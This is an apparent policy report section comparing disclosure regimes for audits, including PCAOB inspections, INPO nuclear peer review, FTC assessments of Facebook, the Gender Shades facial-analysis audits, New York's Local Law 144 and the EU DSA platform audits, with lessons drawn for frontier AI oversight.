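The PCAOB rejects repairs that a firm cannot document, and this checking could improve the repair rate even if the regulator never published anything. Nobody has run the PCAOB's system without the threat of publication, or with immediate publication, so the 66 per cent figure does not show how much the threat contributes.

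### Deloitte loses its protection

Deloitte was the first large accounting firm to have criticisms of its quality control made public. Inspectors visited 18 of its American offices between March and November 2007, according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives. The PCAOB issued its report in 2008 but withheld Part II, which contained those criticisms. In March 2009, shortly before the deadline to fix the problems, Deloitte was still rejecting the criticisms and accusing the regulator of second-guessing, according to the American Banker opinion article *Bankers Beware of Auditors Who Blow Off Their Regulator*.

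On 17 October 2011 the PCAOB reissued its 2008 report on Deloitte with nine more pages, which described auditors who too often relied on little more than the views of the client's management to support important parts of an audit. According to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011), the inspectors suspected that this was partly due to a culture that "allows, or tolerates" such work. Cooley's *PCAOB Eviscerates Deloitte* reports that Deloitte disputed the conclusions.

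By then the inspection was almost four years old, and the PCAOB acknowledged that Deloitte might have fixed the problems since. The PCAOB's *Board Statement Regarding Publication of Inspection Report Quality Control Criticisms* adds that publication reflects only what a firm did in the 12 months after the report and does not show how the firm compares with its rivals. The published findings were therefore of little use to an investor choosing between companies in 2011.

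Exposure did not end the problem at Deloitte either. The PCAOB later published criticisms from another inspection, though it accepted the firm's fixes for problems in the 2008 and 2010 reports, according to Accounting Today. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Criticizes Deloitte, Grant Thornton for Quality Control Issues* eventually reported a fourth consecutive year of such disclosures about both firms. A very large company unhappy with Deloitte can turn to only three other firms of similar size, and it may already pay one of them for consulting work that rules out an audit. A firm of this size therefore faces a weaker threat of losing clients.

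### Whether clients and courts reacted

Publication seems to have been a greater threat to small audit firms. *Disclosure effects of the PCAOB part II reports* examined 158 Part II reports that the PCAOB published between 2004 and 2012. Separations between audit firms and their clients occurred mostly within the first year after a disclosure. The number of published deficiencies also affected whether small American firms gave up their PCAOB registration, which they need to audit public companies. If a weak firm leaves the market, its clients may get better audits elsewhere, but the firm itself has not improved.

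Victoravich, DeLisle and Buslepp (2018), in *Does Part II of the PCAOB inspection report provide new information*, found no evidence that clients reacted when Part II was released. Clients appeared to know beforehand what it contained and whether the firm had dealt with it. Accounting firms can show a favourable report to clients, and some audit committees (the board members who oversee a company's auditors) insist on reading the report before they hire a firm. Small investors have no such leverage, so Part II may be secret mainly from them.

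*No news is bad news* (2018) covers the larger firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. An early version of the research found that their fees fell after a Part II disclosure, which it attributed to a damaged reputation, and that their audit quality rose. This favours publication, but all these studies cover firms that had already failed to satisfy the Board, so they cannot show whether the threat of disclosure led the other firms to act.

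The evidence that inspections as a whole helped is better. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett found that investors responded more strongly to unexpected company earnings after PCAOB inspections began, which suggests that they found the accounts more credible. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* found that auditors became more willing to criticise their clients' financial controls when inspectors had reported more faults in audits of those controls. Neither study separates the effect of private criticism from the effects of public reporting and the fear of punishment.

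Inspection reports that list faulty audits also lead to more lawsuits against the auditor, according to KU News' *Inspection reports expose audit firms to litigation, study finds* (2020). After a bankruptcy, for example, lawyers can use the report as a sign that the auditor has broken the rules before. Accounting firms therefore have reason to prefer secrecy. However, Lundstrom, one of the study's authors, argued that firms' dislike of lawsuits also gives them an important reason to do good audits.

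### The PCAOB in 2026

In August 2026, the PCAOB (2026) released staff slides for discussion. Under the proposals in them, the Board would still keep quality control findings private at first, but would publish more about common failures and how long rulings take. The Board has not adopted the proposals and still applies section 104(g)(2). On 1 September 2026, it added previously private criticisms to two more reports.

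The PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to focus more on firms' quality control systems, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB Chair Plans to Overhaul Inspection Program*. This makes sense, because a bad system can spoil many audits. But the law keeps criticisms of these systems private, so the public could see less of what inspectors find. In June the PCAOB also proposed to drop a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality control (Corso, 2026, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*).

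The public part of the reports has meanwhile become hard to interpret. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the share of inspected audits in which the four largest firms lacked enough evidence for their opinion fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) considers whether the firms had improved or a deregulatory SEC had made the inspectors less strict, and concludes that any answer is speculative because the PCAOB's internal processes are private.

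Two other firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, still had rates of 34 and 33 per cent in 2025. This is mild evidence that inspectors did not become more lenient across the board, though they could have done so with only the biggest firms. Brown had proposed annual summaries of which criticisms firms failed to fix and why the Board rejected their efforts. These summaries would let outsiders judge the regulator without exposing every firm.

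### Peer review at nuclear plants

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to review one another's plants. The presidential commission that investigated the accident had said that meeting the government's requirements was not enough, as GAO noted in 1991. INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other utilities, watch operators at work, interview them and compare their findings with standards the industry helped to write.

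INPO gives each plant a score and shares it with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. An executive whose plant does badly has to face people who understand the problem and would suffer if it led to an accident. The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's regulator, describes how the utilities gave INPO the authority to press individual members for changes. The industry's mutual insurer also requires plants to belong to INPO and considers the scores when it sets premiums, so a bad review can cost money even though the public never sees it.

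The case for secrecy is strongest here. Reviewers want to hear about near misses and bad habits, many of which broke no rule and do not appear in the records. An operator is less likely to describe them if a plaintiff's lawyer or an opponent of nuclear power can read the account. In 1992 a federal appeals court protected this secrecy by allowing the NRC to withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2019) withheld INPO records in full as confidential commercial information.

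The public does not depend on INPO, however, because the NRC inspects plants itself, fines companies that break its rules, can order a reactor to shut down, and publishes its inspection reports. Congress worried that the NRC might leave too much to the industry. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991) examined whether the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own oversight and relying on INPO to warn plants of safety problems instead of issuing its own notices.

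American reactors have become much more reliable since INPO began, going from less than 60 per cent of their maximum possible output in 1980 to about 90 per cent by the early 2000s. INPO's leaders told the commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill that self-regulation had transformed safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The commission was persuaded enough to recommend a similar body for offshore drilling, as NEI Nuclear Notes' *BP Spill Commission Recommends Self-Regulator for Oil Industry Based on Nuclear Model* (2011) reported. The commission's co-chairman had said that any such body would supplement strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

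That record is consistent with the argument that confidentiality encourages candour, but it is weak evidence for it. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators got better training, and larger companies bought many of the plants. No comparable group of American plants had its peer reviews published. Because the reviews are secret, outsiders cannot count how many findings the utilities fixed.

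The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that private pressure can fail for years. INPO had repeatedly criticised the plant, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did not correct the problems. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a severe criticism of its senior management, and the company's chairman and president left soon afterwards. INPO's opinion clearly mattered to the company by then, but its criticism had not been enough to get the problems fixed before the public regulator closed the plant.

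INPO also depends on everyone taking part. Some new nuclear companies are reluctant to join, according to E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*. Like the utilities, frontier AI developers have some interest in one another's conduct, since a serious accident at one could bring stricter rules for all. But they compete for the same customers and staff, whereas most utilities in the 1980s had local monopolies and could share their mistakes without losing business.

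### The assessment of Facebook

In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about their privacy. The settlement, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to hire an independent professional to assess its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. The first assessment went to the FTC, but Facebook had to hand over later ones only if the FTC asked. The order did not require anyone to publish the assessments.

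Facebook hired PwC, one of the four largest accounting firms. PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 concluded that Facebook's controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected. But in December 2015 the Guardian had reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, was using data taken from Facebook. A researcher's personality quiz had collected information about the people who took it and their friends, who had not agreed. Facebook later estimated that up to 87 million people could have been affected. Most of the collection happened before the period PwC assessed, but Facebook spent part of that period trying to get the data deleted.

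A redacted copy of the assessment became public in April 2018, a month after the scandal became front-page news. So much of the description of PwC's testing was blacked out that readers could not tell whether PwC had examined how Facebook policed outside apps, or whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica. They could see that PwC had started from management's statement about the privacy programme, so Facebook had helped decide what PwC would look for.

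A duty to publish adverse findings would not have helped, because PwC's conclusion was favourable. Publishing the scope and tests might have helped, since critics who already knew about the app could have asked why PwC had not covered it.

In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion, alleging that the company's privacy programme had been inadequate, including during years for which PwC had found the controls effective. The new order required the assessor to gather its own evidence and not rely primarily on management's claims, and let the FTC approve or remove the assessor. The assessments were still not routinely public, but in 2023 the FTC proposed further restrictions on Facebook, partly because the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in its privacy programme.

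### When private findings led to repair

Private findings worked best when they reached someone who could penalize the company for ignoring them. INPO's findings went to other chief executives and affected insurance premiums, and the NRC could close a plant if that pressure failed. For offshore drilling, the oil spill commission considered sending evaluations to insurers and government regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). PwC's report on Facebook was favourable, so it gave the FTC no grounds to act.

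Someone other than the company also has to check that it has fixed the problem. A company can assure a regulator in private that it has changed, just as it can assure the public, and the PCAOB's staff found that some firms offered little more than assurances. The delay before publication matters too. Deloitte's managers could reasonably have expected any criticism to reach the public years later, when they could describe it as out of date.

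The need for candour is a good reason to protect an operator's account of a near miss, which reviewers might never hear otherwise, but a weaker reason to withhold conclusions drawn from documents that the auditor has the power to demand. The PCAOB has that power over accounting firms, so its secrecy serves mainly to reward firms that fix the problems it finds. A conditional rule for AI findings could offer developers the same reward, but the deadline for fixes would have to be much shorter than the PCAOB's, since a developer may replace the model within a year.

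The regulator also needs outside scrutiny, because when it judges in private whether repairs are good enough, the public record can look the same whether the regulator is lenient or the industry is well run. Publishing the number of findings, the number of rejected repairs and the reasons for rejecting them would make it easier to distinguish the two, without identifying the companies that had fixed their faults.

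## Published bias audits of facial analysis and hiring software

INPO's reviewers need a plant's cooperation to see how its operators work, but an outsider can test some AI products as an ordinary customer because companies sell access to them online. In 2017 two researchers tested three companies' facial analysis software this way, without an invitation, and then published the results with the companies' names. All three companies released better versions within months.

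Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain hiring software to get an independent bias audit of it and post the results. Few employers have visibly complied, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the others are breaking the law.

### How Gender Shades measured errors

The software classified the gender of faces in customers' photographs as "male" or "female". Researchers tested such software on collections of photographs that mostly showed people with light skin. In one US government collection, almost 80 per cent of the people had light skin, so a product could score well there while often failing on people with dark skin.

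For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. The members came from three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Finland, Iceland and Sweden), which gave the collection a wide range of skin colours and a good number of women. A dermatologist graded each face on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I, the lightest skin, to type VI, the darkest. The researchers counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker, and the two groups were nearly equal in size.

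Gender Shades tested gender classification products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company, on portraits in April and May 2017. The products were right 88 to 94 per cent of the time overall, but most of their errors were on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product misclassified 20.8 per cent of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. IBM's misclassified 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, compared with about 50 per cent for random guessing. Analysing gender and skin type separately would have hidden much of this disparity, since IBM's error rate was 20.3 per cent for all women and 22.4 per cent for all darker-skinned people.

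The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the difference. To check, the researchers separately analyzed the South African portraits, which were of high quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The pattern was much the same, and all of Microsoft's errors on these portraits involved darker-skinned women.

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote "Gender Shades," worked for Microsoft Research when the paper appeared, and Microsoft's product had the lowest overall error rate of those tested. Ordinary rules on auditor independence would have kept her off the team. But the paper describes the test in enough detail for others to rebuild it, as IBM did, and a later audit that she did not work on found an even lower error rate for Microsoft.

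### Notice, publication and repair

On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the three companies a version of the paper that did not name them. The New York Times reported the findings 52 days later, on 9 February 2018, and the published paper named all three companies.

Security researchers disclose software flaws in a similar way. They tell the maker first, so that it can write a fix before criminals learn of the flaw, but they publish even if the maker does nothing. IBM could not keep the findings private by acting early, as an accounting firm can by satisfying the PCAOB, but it could have its improvement reported alongside them. Buolamwini presented the results for IBM's updated product when the study came out.

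*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test with the same portraits in August 2018 and added two companies that Gender Shades had not covered, Amazon and the small face recognition firm Kairos. The table shows the share of faces that each product misclassified.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
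|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 0.0% |

IBM released its new version in 66 days. Microsoft and Face++ took just over six months but made larger improvements. IBM's new version still misclassified about one in six darker-skinned women.

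IBM had reported a much lower error rate of 3.46 per cent for the same group. It had recreated the test but counted only answers for which its software was more than 99 per cent confident. A customer who relied on every answer would have seen an error rate closer to the 17 per cent that the outside researchers found. Without the researchers' repeat test, the public would have had only IBM's account of how well the repair had worked.

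### Whether naming caused the repairs

Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, so they could not compare how fast the named and unnamed companies improved. They also chose the two non-randomly, adding Amazon after learning that police used its software and Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades. The named companies might have improved anyway as they collected more photographs to train their software.

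The larger improvement for darker-skinned women is limited evidence that the audit prompted the changes, because the products already made so few errors on lighter-skinned men that they had little room to improve there. There is better evidence in IBM's and Microsoft's announcements of their new versions, which both referred to Gender Shades. In addition, Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, still made about as many errors in August 2018 as the named companies had made the year before, so the improvement was not industry-wide.

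Similarly, Amazon released an updated product after Raji and Buolamwini published its error rates, according to *Saving Face* (2020), a later study of facial recognition audits. Several companies doing badly in one published audit and improving before the next is fairly strong evidence for publishing audit results, although a single such company would be weak evidence.

Nobody can say how much the companies would have done if the researchers had only shared the findings privately. IBM was already working on its product before the findings were public. But it could expect publication soon, so this work may have been a response to the coming publicity as much as to the findings. Naming several rivals together probably added to the pressure, since each could expect customers to notice if another company fixed the problem first.

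### What the repairs left out

*Saving Face* found that Amazon's and Microsoft's products had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which researchers had publicly tested them. The paper suggests that outside audits may encourage companies to fix such gaps only in the tasks that auditors publicise.

In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms, including on whether they could tell if two photographs showed the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. Matching faces is a different task from classifying gender, so a police force could learn little from a good result on gender classification about whether the software would identify the wrong suspect.

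To make its software work better on a wider range of people, IBM built a large collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, but the users who had uploaded the photographs had not agreed to this use.

In June 2020, during mass protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the facial recognition market, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law governed it, and Amazon suspended police use for at least a year. The protests seem to have been the immediate cause, and accuracy had less to do with these decisions than with the products' earlier history. Gender Shades had still helped build the case against police use, because campaigners and politicians had been citing it in letters to companies and regulators.

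An uninvited audit also depends on someone willing to challenge a large company. Buolamwini (2019) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that she had faced "corporate hostility" for publishing research on bias in an existing product. Outside testers may also violate a product's terms of service or a federal computer crime law. A law requiring companies to arrange audits could spare researchers these risks.

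### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City enacted Local Law 144 in 2021, and its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. The law covers "automated employment decision tools", such as software that scans CVs or scores candidates. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer or employment agency may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices. These requirements also apply to promotions and to remote jobs whose holders report mainly to an office in the city.

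The auditor must have no financial stake in the employer or the result. Its main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most successful group. Suppose a tool screens 1,000 men and 800 women, and passes 300 of the men and 200 of the women to the next stage:

- The selection rate for men is 300 / 1,000 = 30%.
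- The selection rate for women is 200 / 800 = 25%.
- The impact ratio for women is 25 / 30 = 0.83.

Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, is a reason to investigate further. This tool would just pass. But applicants often do not state their sex or race, so the published audits have incomplete data. Suppose another 200 applicants, all women, left the question blank, and the tool selected only 20 of them. The true selection rate for women would be 220 out of 1,000, or 22 per cent, and the ratio would fall to 0.73.

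According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave auditors to work out how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An employer can also leave some past data out of the audit, such as data from a particular period, as long as it discloses the choice.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can post the result and keep using the tool without violating this law, although it may be violating others. The law also does not specify how to correct a biased tool. Its sponsors expected job seekers to read the audits and avoid employers with unfair software, which would give employers a reason to choose fairer tools.

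### How employers decide that the law does not apply

An employer has to post an audit only if its software replaces human judgement or "substantially assists" it. DCWP's rules recognise three ways in which software can do this:

1. The employer relies solely on the software's score, ranking or similar output.
2. It considers other factors too, but gives the output more weight than any one of them.
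3. It uses the output to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's decision.

Two employers can lease the same hiring software and have different audit duties. An employer that interviews only the 50 candidates with the highest scores needs an audit, while one that tells its recruiters to give the score no more weight than work experience can conclude that it does not need one. Those recruiters may still favour high scorers, and rejected applicants have no way of finding out.

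The employer makes this decision itself and does not have to announce or explain it. The law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge it. Laws that define frontier developers by the computing power they use leave less room for interpretation, though the developer still has the best records of how much it used.

Candidates are also poorly placed to report a violation, because they learn about a tool mainly from the notice, and an employer that wrongly decides the law does not apply will not send it.

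### The search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to act as job seekers and look for audits and notices on the websites of 391 employers, about five months after the law came into force. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5 per cent) and notices from 13 (3 per cent). Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, had found results from only five companies in an early search conducted for a trade publication.

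The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used hiring software, or may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, sent notices by email or post, or put the audit somewhere hard to find. Employers may also have been unaware of the law, or have hidden the result of an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which researchers can count the employers that visibly comply but cannot tell which of the rest are violating the law.

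Nearly all the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. This could be because most hiring software treats groups fairly, or because employers with bad results decided that the law didn't cover them or kept their audits private. The study could not determine which explanation was right.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish audits. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation could cost at most $547,500 a year. An audit that shows a low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case that costs the employer far more. Federal regulators had offered no protection to employers that posted audits under a local law.

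Even when an employer complied, the published audit might not have helped many applicants. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, a summary from one of the organisations behind the study, concludes that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the documents. DCWP does not collect the reports in one place, so an applicant has to search each employer's website. Someone who needs work may also apply despite a poor audit. In Fung and colleagues' terms, these applicants have little capacity to choose better.

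### The Comptroller's audit of the city

DCWP relied mainly on complaints to enforce the law. It testified to city legislators that it had not received a significant number and would continue its "education-first approach". Under this law, candidates usually cannot recognise a violation, so the low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers complied.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement. It covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the auditors judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews.

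The Comptroller's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while DCWP had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide from the compliance website RiskTemplate. Neither office could always tell how an employer used its software, so that difficulty does not explain the difference in their findings. DCWP had the most trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. A publication duty is most needed for those employers.

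The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city committed to adopting most of them, but this was only a promise, like the Pentagon's agreement to GAO's recommendations. The published audit did change the advice employers received. In January 2026 the law firm DLA Piper warned clients that they might face stricter enforcement and encouraged them to prepare. An adverse finding about a regulator can make the companies it regulates more careful even before the regulator changes anything.

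Stricter enforcement would catch employers that ignore the law when it clearly covers them. It would have less effect on employers that give a software score slightly too little weight for the law to apply, because the rules allow them to use the software without an audit.

### Why one approach led to repairs and the other to silence

The Gender Shades researchers chose the products, ran the test and published the results, so Microsoft, IBM and Face++ could not avoid the audit by deciding that it did not apply to them. A company that ignored it would still have had its error rate reported in the New York Times. Under Local Law 144, by contrast, the employer decides whether the law covers it, pays the auditor and posts the report. An employer that posts nothing risks little if nobody can tell whether it had anything to report.

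The facial analysis companies also controlled the software that needed fixing. Most employers lease their hiring tools, and usually neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's model or training data. An employer with a bad audit result can complain to the vendor, switch products or stop using hiring software, but it cannot retrain the model. The city regulates employers within its borders but has no comparable power over software companies elsewhere. Requiring frontier developers to publish audit findings would avoid this problem because they build the models being audited.

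Gender Shades tested all three products on the same portraits, so readers could easily compare the results. New York's audits can rely on different employers' past applicants and on different choices about which data to include. If one company has a ratio of 0.85 and another has 0.9, the difference may reflect who applied as much as how fair the software is. Business customers could use the Gender Shades results to choose between facial analysis products, while a job seeker would learn much less from comparing two New York audits.

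The comparison still favors uninvited audits, because Gender Shades is among the best known of them and exposed a fault that companies could largely fix with better data. Casper and his co-authors found a much weaker public response to published findings about frontier AI companies.

The two follow-up studies also measured different things. Raji and Buolamwini tested the products again, but Wright and colleagues could only count documents. Some New York employers may have paid for an audit, disliked the result and stopped using the tool without publishing the audit. In those cases the law would have protected applicants, but there would be no public record of it.

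New York could remove some of this uncertainty by requiring employers to declare whether they use hiring software and, if they think the law does not cover it, to explain why. Inspectors with the power to demand records could then check a sample of the declarations. A missing audit may mean only that the employer reads CVs by hand, but inspectors could prove and punish a false declaration.

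## Audits of large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, requires designated large platforms to publish their auditor's opinion every year, even if it is negative, together with a reply to the auditor's recommendations. It is the largest working scheme that requires technology companies to publish both. The European Commission, the EU's executive, designates the platforms that need an audit, so they cannot decide for themselves that the law does not cover them, as employers can under New York's hiring software law.

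The audit duty applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They include Facebook, TikTok, Google Search, Wikipedia, Booking.com and several pornography sites, so auditors have to apply the same law to very different services.

### What Articles 37 and 42 require

Article 37 requires a platform to hire and pay an independent auditor at least once a year to examine whether it meets its duties under the Act. These range from narrow duties, such as confirming that it has received a user's report of illegal content, to broad ones, such as the duty under Articles 34 and 35 to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to children, elections and public health. An auditor cannot charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or audit a platform to which it sold related consulting services in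 the previous year.

The auditor gives an opinion on each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the auditor must recommend specific measures and a timetable for them. The auditor also gives an overall opinion, which must be negative if the opinion on any duty is negative.

The platform then has one month to adopt an "audit implementation report", which sets out what it will do about each recommendation. It may refuse a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any other steps it has taken to comply. The Commission's detailed rules, available on EUR-Lex, include templates for the audit report and the implementation report. English councils also have a month to respond to a public interest report, but they do not have to give reasons for doing nothing.

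Article 42 requires the platform to publish both documents within three months of receiving the audit. It may first remove confidential information, details that would weaken the security of its service, and anything that could endanger public security or harm users. The Commission and the regulator in the platform's home country receive the full text and the reasons for the removals. This is a sensible safeguard for any redaction rule, including the one in Illinois's 2026 law, because someone other than the company can see what it has removed.

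A regulator that has the full text may still not release it to the public. X, formerly Twitter, redacted parts of its published risk assessment, which falls under the same redaction rule. The Commission refused to consider releasing the full version, citing a general presumption that such reports should stay confidential. The European Ombudsman (2026), who investigates complaints about EU institutions, disagreed and regretted that the Commission had not followed her recommendation to assess the report for disclosure. Her recommendation covered the redacted parts, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*.

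A platform's implementation report, which responds to the audit's recommendations, gets less scrutiny than the audit. BDO, the accounting firm that audited X in 2025, stated that it had not examined X's implementation report and gave no assurance about it. The next regular check on a platform's promises is therefore the following year's audit. A platform can refuse a recommendation without breaching Article 37, but the Commission can fine it up to 6 per cent of its global annual turnover for breaching the duty that the recommendation concerns.

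### Results in 2024 and 2025

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) gives the fullest count of the results. It compares 23 audits that platforms published in late 2025 with the 19 from the first cycle a year earlier. KPMG is an accounting firm that sells these audits, including TikTok's, so some of the opinions it counted were its own.

In the first audit cycle, 16 of 19 platforms (84 per cent) received an overall negative opinion. Wikipedia was the only platform without a negative opinion on any duty. In the second cycle, 19 of 23 platforms received an overall negative opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a fully positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion because the Commission was investigating so many aspects of their conduct.

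The shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX also had to be audited but had not published an audit report by December 2025. The Commission publishes its list of designated platforms, so anyone could see that their reports were missing.

Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* gives the same totals, but it takes them from KPMG, so it does not independently confirm them. It also does not mention that Facebook and Instagram received no overall opinion.

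A platform that fails a single duty receives a negative overall opinion, so such an opinion is weaker evidence of poor compliance than it sounds. In 2025 only 6 per cent of the opinions on individual duties were negative. If a platform had 75 duties and a 6 per cent chance of failing each one, independently of the others, its chance of passing them all would be 0.94 to the power of 75, or about 1 per cent. Real failures are not independent, but the calculation shows why almost every platform fails overall, including those that meet most of their duties.

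The opinions on individual duties are more informative. Between the two cycles, the share of negative opinions fell from 11 to 6 per cent and the share of positive ones rose from 72 to 79 per cent. These figures from KPMG show that the changes varied greatly by duty.

| Duty | Negative, 2024 | Negative, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling people who report content what the platform decided (Article 16.5) | 15% | 43% |
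| Processing those reports properly (16.6) | 36% | 14% |
| Giving users reasons for restricting their content (17.1) | 26% | 5% |
| Giving priority to reports from "trusted flaggers", such as approved expert groups (22.1) | 0% | 23% |
| Publishing figures on content moderation (15.1) | 31% | 22% |
| Avoiding manipulative design (25.1) | 26% | 5% |
| Offering recommendations that do not rely on profiling (38) | 22% | 0% |

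Platforms did worst at telling people who had reported illegal content what would happen to it and how they could challenge the decision. Only about one in five received a fully positive opinion on this duty in 2025.

Part of the overall improvement may be artificial. The overall percentages leave out duties on which an auditor gave no opinion, and auditors often gave none where the Commission was investigating, which is where faults are most likely. The 2025 figures also include four new platforms. Wikipedia went from no negative opinions to the highest share of them, but its auditor judged whole articles of the Act at once. KPMG then counted each negative opinion as a failure on every duty in that article, which can overstate the number of faults.

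### The third cycle

Platforms began to publish their third set of audits in late 2026. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) covers the documents available on 1 December. Some platforms had not yet published theirs, so a full count of the audit opinions was not yet possible.

Pornhub again refused to verify the age of everyone who visits its site. It argued that age checks would push people towards less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected this reasoning and judged that Pornhub had failed to protect minors for the second year in a row.

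FTI also disagreed with AliExpress, a Chinese online marketplace that the Commission had fined €550 million over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its platform as very low, but FTI concluded that the company had not shown that its measures against illegal, unsafe and suspected counterfeit goods were effective enough.

Other auditors gave no opinion on some of the most important duties. KPMG did not judge how well TikTok protected minors or handled reports of illegal content, because regulators in Brussels or Dublin were investigating. Deloitte left out seven areas for Shein, a Chinese shopping platform. Comparing years has also become harder because several platforms have changed how they score risks and Meta has merged its assessments of Facebook and Instagram.

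### What the auditors tested

Holznagel's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* reviews most of the 2024 reports and finds that many auditors never said what the law required. Article 23, for example, requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. To judge whether a platform does this, an auditor has to decide how often a user must post such content for it to count as "frequently."

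EY, which audited Facebook, mostly copied the wording of the Act and added Facebook's own definitions. Under its contract, EY would not give opinions on legal interpretation. Facebook's threshold for "frequently" started at seven violations in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours. Holznagel considers this surprisingly generous to offenders, but EY did not say whether it was good enough.

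This resembles the problem of auditing an AI developer against its own safety framework. But publication had some benefit, because outsiders could read Facebook's definition in the audit and criticise it.

Auditors also did little testing. EY submitted, or watched someone submit, a report of illegal content on Facebook and confirmed that Facebook sent a receipt. EY did not report whether it tried different kinds of account or different routes through the site. An auditor could instead have sent hundreds of reports and measured how Facebook handled them.

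Limited testing is most serious for recommender systems, which choose what each user sees and can spread false or harmful posts widely. In its audit of YouTube, EY gave no assurance on the design, operation or monitoring of algorithms, on the grounds that algorithms might not work as intended and might reproduce their programmers' biases. KPMG's audit of TikTok and Deloitte's audit of LinkedIn contain similar statements. Holznagel argues that the risks EY cited are reasons to examine the algorithms.

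EY compared YouTube's documentation and code with the main factors that YouTube publicly says it uses for recommendations. This can reveal a false description, but not whether the system leads teenagers to videos about self-harm. An auditor could investigate that by creating test accounts that behave like different users and recording what the system shows them. Articles 27 and 38 require platforms to explain their recommendations and offer a version without profiling, which a platform can do while its recommendations remain harmful. The absence of negative opinions on these articles in 2025 is therefore limited evidence that platforms' recommendations are safe.

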